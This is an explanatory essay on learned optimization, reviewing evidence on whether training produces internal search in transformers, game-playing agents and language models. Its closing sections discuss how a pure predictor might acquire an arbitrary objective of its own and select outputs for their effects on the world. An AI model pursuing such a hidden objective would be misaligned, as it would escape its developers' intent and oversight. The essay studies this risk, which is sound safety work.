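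A chess search, for instance, needs parts that list the legal moves, predict the resulting positions, score them and pick the best. The part that lists moves doesn't reduce the loss until another part uses the list. A part that scores positions is useful sooner, because it can be a heuristic for judging the current position. Once a network can score positions, looking one move ahead improves its play, and looking two moves ahead may improve it further. So a network could develop gradually from using heuristics to shallow search and then deeper search, provided the training data contain enough problems that a shallow search can solve.

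In the AXRP interview, Hubinger mentioned another way gradient descent might find search. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a huge number of sub-networks even before training, some of which are already close to a good solution, and training strengthens those. A sufficiently large network might by chance contain something close to a search, which would leave gradient descent less to build. If this is right, larger networks should learn to search more easily.

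### Transformers trained to find paths

Researchers can test whether gradient descent can find search by training small transformers on problems that seem to require it and then examining what the networks have learned. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find paths through trees with 16 nodes, each splitting into at most two branches. The input listed the tree's connections in shuffled order and named the root and a goal at the end of one branch. The network had to output the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

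The hard part is picking the branch that leads to the goal at each fork. The network did this by working backward from the goal. The first layer labelled each node with the name of its parent, the node one step closer to the root. The second layer looked up the goal's parent, and each later layer looked up the parent of the node the previous layer had reached, so six layers could climb five connections. To test this, the researchers replaced part of a layer's output with the same layer's output on a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the layer only supplies that node, the swap should make no difference, and on paths of up to five connections the network performed nearly as well as before.

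For longer paths, the network also climbed from several other nodes in parallel. It stored these partial paths at input positions it did not otherwise need, such as commas, and joined the ones that overlapped. When the researchers overwrote the stored paths, the predictions changed substantially only on paths of more than five connections. When joining partial paths was still not enough, the network used a heuristic that favoured branches continuing beyond the next node.

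The climb, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining, works on new trees, so gradient descent can find a general algorithm and not just stored answers. But every node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. The task looks like search when starting from the root, but the network works from the goal, which mostly removes the need to search. On this evidence, its main mechanism would not make it a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense.

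Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, prevented this workaround by using maps of one-way connections, where several connections can lead into a point and several can lead out. Given a start and a goal, a six-layer transformer had to output the next point on a path between them. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of search steps needed to distinguish the right direction from the wrong ones. They trained each network on 883 million freshly generated maps of up to 41 points.

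The choice of training maps made a large difference. When the researchers connected points at random, the lookahead was usually only one or two, and networks trained on such maps did poorly at a lookahead of five, even though training occasionally included such cases. The researchers then designed a training set that made every lookahead up to 20 equally common and removed the obvious shortcuts. Networks trained on it were nearly perfect on all the kinds of map tested. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

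The researchers found a procedure in the successful networks that worked on all the points at once. For each point, the network kept a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, merging their sets adds point 5 to point 1's set. A set can double in size with every layer, so the number of points the network can cover grows exponentially with depth. The researchers analysed 2,000 inputs and could explain nearly all the trained networks' answers this way. The same analysis did not find the procedure in an untrained network. The procedure is closer to search than backward chaining is, because the network chooses among the points next to the start by whether the goal is reachable from them. However, this criterion is very simple and does not compare path lengths.

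Larger maps were much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 different random starting values for each map size. After 236 million examples, the share that had learned the task fell towards zero as the maps grew. On maps of up to 31 points, larger networks reached mediocre performance sooner, but size made no clear difference to how much more training they needed to reach a full solution. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger maps.

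Training got stuck at a mediocre level, as one would expect if half a search is worth little more than none. The results are also evidence against the idea that larger networks learn search more easily because they are more likely to contain a search procedure by chance. But that evidence comes from very small networks, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. They also suggest trying a curriculum that moves from easy cases to hard ones, so that a shallow search would be useful before the network needs a deep one.

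*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies the task of telling whether two points on a map are connected, and proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances up to 3^L steps. In its experiments, two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate for points fewer than 9 steps apart and three-layer networks for points fewer than 27 steps apart, but both were unreliable beyond those limits. Six layers could therefore cover 729 steps, whereas breadth-first search would need a separate round for each step. The networks learned a mixture of the general algorithm and a heuristic, even though an exact solution was within reach.

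*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search. Depth-first search follows one path until it fails, then backs up and tries another. The proof keeps the first layer fixed and relies on a designed curriculum, so it shows that gradual training can lead to search, but not that ordinary training data make this possible. The paper also notes that large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics rather than the exact procedure in the proof. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the network is not given the tree in advance and has to discover it by acting, without being told when to branch or turn back.

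### Recurrence and memory

All these limits are tighter for a network that has to answer in a single pass. Brinkmann and colleagues note that a standard transformer must spread the steps of a repeated procedure across its layers in one forward pass, which they think pushes it toward shortcuts. Their network learned to use spare input positions for some working memory, but training could not give it more layers.

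Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to be more likely in architectures that can save information and return to it later. A recurrent network carries its internal activations from one step to the next, so it can continue a computation and reuse intermediate results. Writing out its reasoning gives a transformer additional steps in a similar way. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with written steps can learn to solve the tree task by writing the path from the goal back to the root and then reversing it.

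Recurrence may make search easier for gradient descent to find, as well as giving the model more time to run it. Because a recurrent network reuses its parameters, gradient descent has to find an operation such as merging sets of reachable points only once, and any improvement to it helps at every step. Looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, have the same advantage, and Saparov and colleagues suggest that they might overcome the difficulties found in their study.

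In the chess example, running a block of 15 layers eight times before each move gives the network 120 sequential steps. The network could then examine the lines in batches and keep only the best result so far, which takes much less memory than holding 810,000 positions at once. It could also use something like alpha-beta pruning, because the results of early batches could determine which later lines to skip.

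## Why varied and planning-heavy tasks reward search

Recurrence can make search easier to learn, but gradient descent will produce it only if the task rewards it. The argument's second premise is that some tasks do. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be most useful in diverse, branching tasks, where a model repeatedly encounters new situations and each choice leads to several further choices.

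Tic-tac-toe does not reward search, because a player can avoid losing by following a short list of rules: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise make or prevent a double threat, and otherwise prefer the centre to the corners and the corners to the sides. A network that has learned these rules gains nothing by comparing longer sequences of moves.

Chess has far more positions than anyone could store. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million positions. In 1,000 games from the following month, only 14.7% of the positions were already in that collection, mostly from the first few moves. A table of stored answers would have no move for the other 85%. A model that searches can work out a move when a new position comes up, whereas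 training can correct a bad heuristic only after it has failed.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, which either the training process or the trained network can do. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking the best of 1,024 options, for example, takes ten bits.

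Suppose training can do P bits of optimization in total, and the task consists of N distinct cases, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization on each case uses up f(x) of the training bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics. Since no heuristic helps with more than one case, each case gets only (P − f(x))/N bits of tuning. The network's own x bits don't have to be divided in this way, because it can apply all of them to whichever case it faces. The total for each case is therefore

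(P − f(x))/N + x.

The toy model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. Raising x by one bit adds one bit to every case but takes away f′(x)/N bits of tuning from each, where f′(x) is the amount of training that extra bit requires. So more search raises the total as long as N is larger than f′(x).

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, each bit of search requires 50 bits of training. The total is then 1000/N + (1 − 50/N)x, and x can be at most 20, because 20 bits of search use all 1,000 bits of training. Search increases the total when N, the number of cases, is greater than 50.

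| Distinct cases (N) | Everything spent on tuning (x = 0) | Everything spent on search (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits per case | 20 bits per case |
| 50 | 20 bits per case | 20 bits per case |
| 1,000 | 1 bit per case | 20 bits per case |

The threshold rises if a partly built search is useless. Suppose the first 500 bits spent on search bring no benefit, and every 50 bits after that add one bit of search. The 1,000-bit budget then yields at most 10 bits of search, which beats tuning only when there are more than 100 cases. If the useless first part takes more than 1,000 bits, training never produces a search, however varied the task is.

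Running time also limits x, as Hubinger and colleagues note. Twenty bits amounts to picking the best of about a million options, which is a lot for a single forward pass. If the network has time for only five bits, enough to pick the best of 32, each of the 1,000 cases gets 5.75 bits instead of 20, still much more than the one bit that tuning alone provides.

If the toy model is roughly right, developers could make learned optimizers less likely by training many separate models on narrow tasks, an option Hubinger and colleagues mention. Developers of general-purpose models instead train on as wide a range of tasks as they can.

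### When cases share heuristics

The toy model's weakest assumption is that the cases have no useful heuristics in common. In chess, for example, keeping the king safe is good advice in millions of positions. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N, the number of cases, is somewhat vague, because one can divide a task into cases at several levels. In chess, N is enormous if every position is a separate case, but small if positions that call for the same principles are grouped together.

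General heuristics can remove the advantage of search completely. Suppose training can also produce heuristics that help in every case, and that adding one bit to every case takes 20 training bits with these heuristics and 50 with search. The heuristics are then more efficient than search, regardless of the number of cases. Using the whole training budget on them gives every case 50 bits, while using it on search gives 20.

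General heuristics probably stop helping at some point, though. If that happens after 30 bits, they use 600 bits of the budget, and using the other 400 for search adds 8 bits, for a total of 38. With 1,000 cases, using those 400 bits to tune for individual cases would add only 0.4 bits. The best network in this version relies mostly on heuristics and adds a small search, which is close to what Rohin Shah expected of real systems.

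Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a neural network can play chess without a search program. They had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, score every legal move in 530 million positions, and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To choose a move, a simple program ran the network once for each legal move and played the one with the highest predicted score. This system reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training.

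Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained in a straightforward way to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The transformer plays well, and it cannot be doing so from memory. But either an internal search or very good general heuristics could explain its strength and the number of new positions it handles.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of cases directly in a simpler task. Each case was a hidden linear rule, and a transformer had to predict the rule's next output from a series of examples. After training on 32 rules, it did worse on new rules than ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule to data. After training on 32,768 rules, it matched ridge regression on new rules. Above some level of diversity, the network thus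 used a general method instead of memorised cases, much as the toy model predicts, although a general method for fitting rules need not be a search.

The reasons for the switch are less clear. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute it to the relative speeds at which the memorising and generalising parts of a network learn, rather than to the network running out of room to memorise. This fits the toy model, in which the scarce resource is training rather than storage. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that networks above the threshold kept moving closer to the memorising solution during training, in some settings faster than they approached the general one. More training on the same cases can therefore work against the effect of diversity.

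In reinforcement learning, task diversity also seems to help only up to a point. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained on more varied tasks started on new kinds of task at nearly the level they had reached on earlier ones, even when the best policy had a different structure. But their success rate on the new tasks levelled off, while they continued to improve on the old ones.

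### Board games with and without search

In board games, researchers can measure how much search adds to a trained network by switching the search on and off. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations. It repeatedly follows promising or little-tried moves to a new position, has the network evaluate that position, and updates the average score of each move along the way.

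Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger, even though training had already made its network a strong player. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured playing strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, scored 3,055, 2,130 points lower. That was still nearly as strong as the full 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion and scored 3,144 using its own search.

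Ruoss and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess, using AlphaZero (DeepMind's version of the method for several games) and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program that builds on it). The chess Elo ratings come from a separate tournament and are not comparable with the Go figures.

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores positions | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
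| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In both programs, search adds more than 400 points over the better of the two versions without it. Search has stayed valuable as the networks have improved. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with a newer transformer and full search, outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

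More training can replace some of this search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to be equally strong. At this rate, a hundredfold increase in training would replace a 225-fold increase in search.

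Jones found this surprising, because playing seems to take so much less computation than training. Jones's explanation is that search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The toy model divides the training bits by N for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that tree search can replace up to about 40 times as much training computation, but that the amount it can replace suddenly shrinks toward zero as a network approaches perfect play. Search would add nothing to a perfect chess network, just as it adds nothing to the rules for tic-tac-toe.

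Search is less useful in many other tasks. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that also learns to predict the results of its actions, by altering or removing parts of its planning. In most environments, search mattered mainly during training, where it gave the network better moves to imitate and more informative experience. Shallow planning often did as well as deep planning. After training, search helped strongly only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. So a trained policy can do well without looking ahead, even on some tasks that involve many steps.

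### When programmers supply the search

The search in all these programs is hand-written, so their success shows that search is useful but not that training produces it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search may even make learned search less likely. If the surrounding program already compares the options, the network only has to judge them.

This effect depends on diminishing returns. In the toy model, a hard-coded search that adds 15 bits to every case raises the total but leaves the best value of x unchanged, since one more learned bit is worth as much as before. In a real game, a second search inside the network would mostly cover continuations that the hard-coded search had already examined, so it would be worth less.

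However, the networks in these programs also learn by imitating the search. AlphaGo Zero's training adjusts the network so that its immediate move probabilities match those the search produced. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same kind of training for Leela's BT4 network, which learns from recorded counts of how often the search visited each move. A network might need only heuristics to predict a search's result in one forward pass, but it might predict better if it did some searching of its own. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 plays at grandmaster level without any outside search. A hard-coded search may therefore reduce the need for internal search during play but still reward it during training.

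Training alongside a search doesn't necessarily give a network what it needs to plan on its own. In MuZero, the network suggests which actions are worth considering, and the search uses a learned model to predict where they lead. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) let the search explore without these suggestions. Planning still worked somewhat in Cart Pole, a simple balancing task, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The suggestions had apparently kept the search away from actions whose results the model predicted badly. Networks that play without any hard-coded search, such as the Sokoban agents discussed below, are a more direct test of whether training produces search.

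### World models without search

A search has to predict what each option would lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, in which the chances of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent can see the current state and receives a goal of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. Its success rate on every goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

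Let q be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate of q with an error of at most

√(2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For q = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.0075 when n = 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

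The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent bets on how many times the door will open in 100 pushes, pressing a red button for at most k times or a blue button for more than k. A competent agent presses blue when k is 10 and red when k is 50. Its choice switches when k is near 30, which shows that the probability of the door opening is about 0.3, even though the agent never states it.

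The multi-step goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state, and to agents that can achieve a smaller range of goals.

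An agent can have a world model in this sense without searching. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A complete table of the best action for every goal and every history of events would pass the test. The door's probability could be worked out from the table's entries, but the table would never predict anything or compare options. The Manhattan network described earlier is a less extreme example, with an accurate internal map and no sign that it compares routes.

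Such a table would be impossibly large in practice, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their length. An agent that achieves most of them must compute its answers, and search is one way to do so. If its network already predicts the results of actions in a form that other parts of the network can use, gradient descent has less to build to produce search. In the toy model's terms, a usable world model lowers f(x), so search becomes worthwhile with fewer cases. The theorem therefore makes learned search more plausible for general agents but does not show that they have it.

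### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution is the one known case in which a process that selects only for performance has produced powerful optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants with animals. Evolution tuned plants' responses directly and had to divide that tuning among many conditions, so the responses are fairly simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they currently perceive, and humans do this well enough to cope with environments none of their ancestors encountered.

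In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020), Mugan and MacIver studied which environments reward planning by simulating prey that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased them. Some prey planned with a Monte Carlo tree search, the same kind of method AlphaGo Zero uses, and simulated up to 5,000 states before each move. That is enough to look about six moves ahead when four directions are available. Other prey acted from habit. They picked a route that had worked before, favoring more successful routes, and followed it to the end.

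Habit worked as well as planning in open spaces, which resembled open water, and in very cluttered ones. In open spaces the best escape was nearly always to keep to the edges, and in cluttered spaces there were few ways through. Planning was clearly better in patchy environments between these extremes, such as savannas, where prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator the wrong way. This advantage depended on good eyesight. When the researchers shortened the prey's vision in the environments with the most varied escape routes, planners survived no more often than prey that could see far but acted from habit.

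In these results, the number of different layouts mattered less than whether the best action depended on details that the prey could see only at the time. Prey that acted from habit in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones survived about as often as prey that always planned. Mugan and MacIver note that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while habit always takes the same amount, so an animal has good reason to plan only where it helps.

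However, the simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of planning. The planners had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. The habits were fixed sequences that ignored the predator once they had begun, so they were more like memorised routes than heuristics. Mugan and MacIver did not test a rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator", which responds to the predator's position without simulating possible futures. Planning beat memorised routes in patchy environments, but good heuristics might have performed much closer to planning.

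Some evidence suggests that real animals look ahead. Mugan and MacIver cite recordings from rats that paused at a fork in a maze. While a rat stood still, the brain activity that normally represents its location represented successive places ahead of it along the possible paths. A claim about search requires internal evidence like this, because a pause alone could have many explanations.

The genome's small size also pushed evolution toward compact solutions, an effect that Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel. Ordinary training has no such funnel, but one could appear if an outer training process learned to design network architectures, because a single design policy would have to work for many different problems.

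Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Evolution shows that selection for performance can produce a system that searches, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens. Most species survive without anything like human planning, and people may give the human case too much weight because it is their own. People can also spend minutes or days on a decision, far longer than a single forward pass allows.

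## Predicting a world that contains optimizers

Humans, the planners that evolution produced, wrote most of the text used to train language models. These are generative models, which learn to predict or produce data, and their basic training does not reward winning games or reaching destinations. The third premise is still a reason to expect search in them. Much of the data comes from people and processes that optimize, and the most compact way to predict an optimizer may be to represent its goal and compute what would achieve it.

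### How an objective compresses data

Suppose a driver in Manhattan passes 20 junctions, each with a choice of left, right or straight on. Recording the ride turn by turn takes about 32 bits. If the driver always takes the fastest route, a model with a map can reconstruct the ride from its start and destination. Specifying the destination as one of 4,580 intersections takes only about 12 bits, even if the ride is twice as long.

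Much other data has this structure. Each line of a proof helps establish the theorem. Programmers revise their code until it works, so a model that has to complete a sorting function will usually predict badly unless its completion sorts. Traders buy gold where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps the price nearly the same everywhere. Natural selection gave dolphins and tuna similar streamlined bodies, so anyone who knows that an animal swims fast can guess much of its shape.

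Physical systems fit the premise, but they also show its main weakness. A chain hanging between two hooks settles into the shape with the least potential energy, so the positions of the hooks and the length of the chain determine where every link lies. Each link moves under the forces on it until they balance, without the chain comparing shapes. A model of the chain need not compare shapes either, because the curve has a formula, y = a cosh(x/a), where a depends on the same positions and length. "It minimizes energy" is an accurate and very short description, even though neither the chain nor the model searches. The premise is therefore a better reason to expect search in chess or mathematics, where nobody knows a formula for the best move or the next step of a proof.

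### Predicting an expert's next move

A model trained on records of chess games assigns a probability to each possible next move. Its loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the move the player made.

A model predicting an expert's chess moves could use surface patterns, such as which replies usually follow a given opening or that players usually recapture a lost piece. It could also pick up the player's habits, like a fondness for early queen exchanges. Or it could search for a good move, since an expert will probably find it.

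Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and one wins a piece through a sequence that takes some foresight to spot. Experts play that move 80% of the time, and otherwise choose equally often among nine other natural-looking moves.

| How the model assigns probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Equally to all 30 legal moves | 4.91 bits |
| Equally to the ten natural-looking moves | 3.32 bits |
| 99.99% to the winning move, the rest to the other nine | 3.29 bits |
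| 80% to the winning move, the rest to the other nine | 1.36 bits |

Finding the winning move greatly reduces the prediction loss, but only if the model also assigns some probability to the player's mistakes. A model that predicts near-perfect play does hardly better than one that uses only how natural each move looks, because each mistake by the player incurs a huge loss. The best predictor therefore combines the quality of the moves with information about the player.

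The table doesn't depend on how the model finds the winning move. Good heuristics might be enough, as they may be for the transformer that reached grandmaster level on Lichess. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) uses chess to argue that thinking about the future can help a model predict even the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol), since the best move depends on how the opponent will respond. The chess example is an illustration, and the post reports no experiment on chess.

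### From words to the people who write them

Hubinger and colleagues applied the premise to people, who often optimize. A system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization, and it could reuse the same machinery to optimize. Predicting someone's behaviour might even require running a process similar to human judgement, with internal motives for choosing one thing over another. They thought this could matter even for tasks that never mention people, as long as people produced the training data. People produced most of the data that language models learn from.

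The weak point is the assumption of reuse, since a network may have machinery for working out what a chess player would do and use it only to predict chess players.

A model may not need to represent people. If it trains only on Wikipedia, it could learn which words tend to occur together. It could instead represent the things the articles describe and the people who write about them, or, in principle, every particle on Earth. Any of these approaches could produce the same articles, and word statistics require by far the least computation.

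According to an argument from 2021, as training data captures more detail about the processes behind it, modelling those processes becomes easier than modelling the surface patterns of each kind of data separately. If developers add tweets to the training data, a model of word statistics has to learn most of the new material separately, apart from the grammar, while a model that represents people can reuse most of what it has already learned. Similarly, a random number generator is enough to predict a list of heads and tails, but for a high-resolution video of the tosses, it may be easier to simulate a spinning coin.

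Text captures some processes poorly, though. Writing about a storm includes only what people noticed and recorded, so a model trained on text can predict what people think about storms much more easily than it can predict the weather.

Shallow patterns also account for most of the early improvement in the loss. On a 500-token page where a single token depends on following the argument, raising the probability of that token from 10% to 90% saves about 3.2 bits. Raising the probability of every correct token by a relative 1%, say from 50% to 50.5%, saves about 7.2 bits. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss more for a long time by learning grammar, place names and common typing errors than by learning to reason. Reasoning can still reduce the loss after the shallow patterns have been learned, but a small model may never reach that point.

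Even when shallow patterns are not enough to predict a text, a model may not need search. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28, which takes only a fixed procedure for multiplication.

### When prediction is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that training on human text leaves room for a model to improve beyond the ability of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that reads 8633 and has to predict the next number must factor it. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to manage this with large primes.

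Other kinds of text have the same asymmetry. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. Someone who spends an hour on a rap verse can try many rhymes and discard most, but a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. People also make mistakes, and a model has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes the same errors, without being equally prone to error herself.

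Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being a human. In the comments, readers objected that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty, since people can always get better at what they do. One reviewer thought the argument showed only that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task. The reviewer also pointed out that the title is about what GPT models are, while the argument is about the task they train on.

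The narrower conclusion still matters for learned optimization. If the writer searched for a result and the model has to predict it, training rewards any computation that finds that result. The reward for search may be largest in text that took people a long time to write, but a single forward pass is also most likely to have too few steps for the search there. The network may then learn a rough shortcut to the writer's conclusion, or predict badly.

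A model's strengths need not match those of the people it learns from, either. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discussed whether a model that imitates goal-directed people also picks up their goal-directed thinking, and how unevenly its abilities might develop. People learn over many words to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray, whereas a model might go wrong in the same place every time. Yet habryka expected such a model to be far better than any human at memorising facts and predicting text. Good prediction overall is therefore weak evidence that a model has copied how people plan.

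### One solver for many sets of rules

Ruthenis's *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022) draws a stronger conclusion from the variety of the world. It starts with an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Researchers could interpret only one of the agent's layers, which located objects in the game. The game's levels varied only in where objects were placed, while the rules stayed the same. The researchers suggested that networks learn interpretable features only where the training data is varied enough.

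Ruthenis then imagines varying the rules. Engineers could train 1,000 agents on 1,000 games, plus a manager that picks the right agent for each game. One network trained on all the games would have to do the work of the whole group, and it could save memory by keeping only what the agents have in common. Since the agents use different heuristics but all win, the shared part would be a procedure for winning under whatever rules it is given, which Ruthenis identifies with an optimizer.

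The real world resembles such a collection of games. Chemistry follows from physics, but molecules behave so differently from particles that they need their own rules, as do cells, minds and economies. Mathematicians likewise work with the cosine through its own properties rather than through the axioms of set theory. A model that has to predict all these levels and cope with new ones cannot store heuristics for each in advance. Ruthenis concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be a learned optimizer, even one trained only on mathematics, but calls the argument speculative.

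The doubtful step is the one from "they all win" to an optimizer, because the summary leaves out how a network would win under any rules. A network given a new game could search for good moves, but it could also rely on heuristics that many games share, such as keeping its options open. The same difficulty arose in the toy model, where the argument for search became much weaker once different cases shared heuristics. For a predictive model, winning means assigning high probability to the right data. The general solver that Ruthenis describes would be a very good predictor, but it wouldn't necessarily have goals about anything outside its predictions.

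### Four claims about a predictive model

When people say that a language model contains an optimizer, they may mean that it represents one, simulates one, searches to predict better, or has its own objective across its predictions. Each of these claims can be true without the others, except that simulating an optimizer involves representing it in some form.

To represent an optimizer, a model only needs information about the optimizer's aim, in a form that affects the model's predictions. For example, a chess model might encode that White is trying to trap the queen. Researchers can test for this by training a probe to read the aim from the activations, then changing the encoded aim by causal intervention and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. The premise supports this claim well, because information about an aim often improves a model's predictions, whether or not the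 model searches. The Manhattan network's goal compass is a representation of this kind, and that network shows no sign of comparing routes.

A model that simulates an optimizer also reproduces how the optimizer decides. If the player considers three moves and rejects two, the simulation evaluates all three. The premise supports this only where copying the process is an efficient way to predict its outcome. Often it will not be, just as a formula can predict where the chain settles without simulating its motion. A language model can simulate more of a character's decision process when it writes out the character's deliberations.

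The objectives inside a simulation belong to the characters. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to track both characters' incompatible goals. The same model can write a villain's scheme and the mistake that ruins it. When the scene ends, the model stops predicting the villain, and nothing in ordinary prediction would make it continue.

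A model that searches to predict better compares candidate answers, interpretations or continuations by how well they fit the text. Search can help even when the text does not come from an optimizer. A trivial program can multiply primes and print the product followed by its factors, but a model may have to try out divisors to predict those factors. Conversely, a model can predict a chess expert's routine recapture by pattern alone, although the expert is an optimizer. Optimizers in the data therefore support the claim that models learn to search only indirectly, by supplying many problems whose answers are hard to find. The model must also have enough sequential steps and lack a heuristic that needs less computation. Researchers have since measured some planning inside language models. In a method called algorithm distillation, models trained on the records of learning agents can reproduce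 some of the learning.

A model has an objective of its own only if one criterion governs its outputs across unrelated inputs, such as recipes, chess games and news reports. A model that always searches for the most probable continuation meets this condition in a weak sense, but its criterion concerns only how well its predictions fit the data. Safety researchers worry that the model selects outputs for their effects on the world. The need to predict optimizers gives little reason to expect this, because the data comes from people with conflicting aims, and a model that pursued any one of those aims everywhere would predict people with other aims badly.

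### Could a pure predictor acquire its own objective?

According to one argument from 2022, training could produce an optimizer even if engineers want only a world model. Suppose they train a network to predict the second half of surveillance videos from the first. A detailed model of everything the videos might show would take a very large number of bits to specify. An optimizer that works out what it needs to know from each video could be much simpler. Many different objectives would do equally well during training, as long as accurate prediction serves them, whereas only about one detailed world model fits the data. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore find an optimizer with some arbitrary objective first.

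The same argument includes reasons why this might not happen. Gradient descent favors whatever lowers the loss immediately, so it begins with shallow heuristics based on surface patterns, and these may leave too little to gain from anything deeper. The optimizer would have to infer how the world works from a single video, while training draws on all of them, and this inference would take time in every forward pass. It is also unclear how heuristics would develop into a general optimizer. The argument depends heavily on a preference for short programs, but the evidence for simplicity bias concerns the functions that networks compute, not the length of the programs they run.

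A further objection is that next-token training does not reward steering the world. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, the training text already exists, so the next token is the same whatever the model predicts. Suppose a story can continue with a sunny day, which makes the rest easy to predict, or a storm, which makes it hard. A model would gain nothing by giving extra probability to the sunny day, and it would get a higher loss if the text contained the storm.

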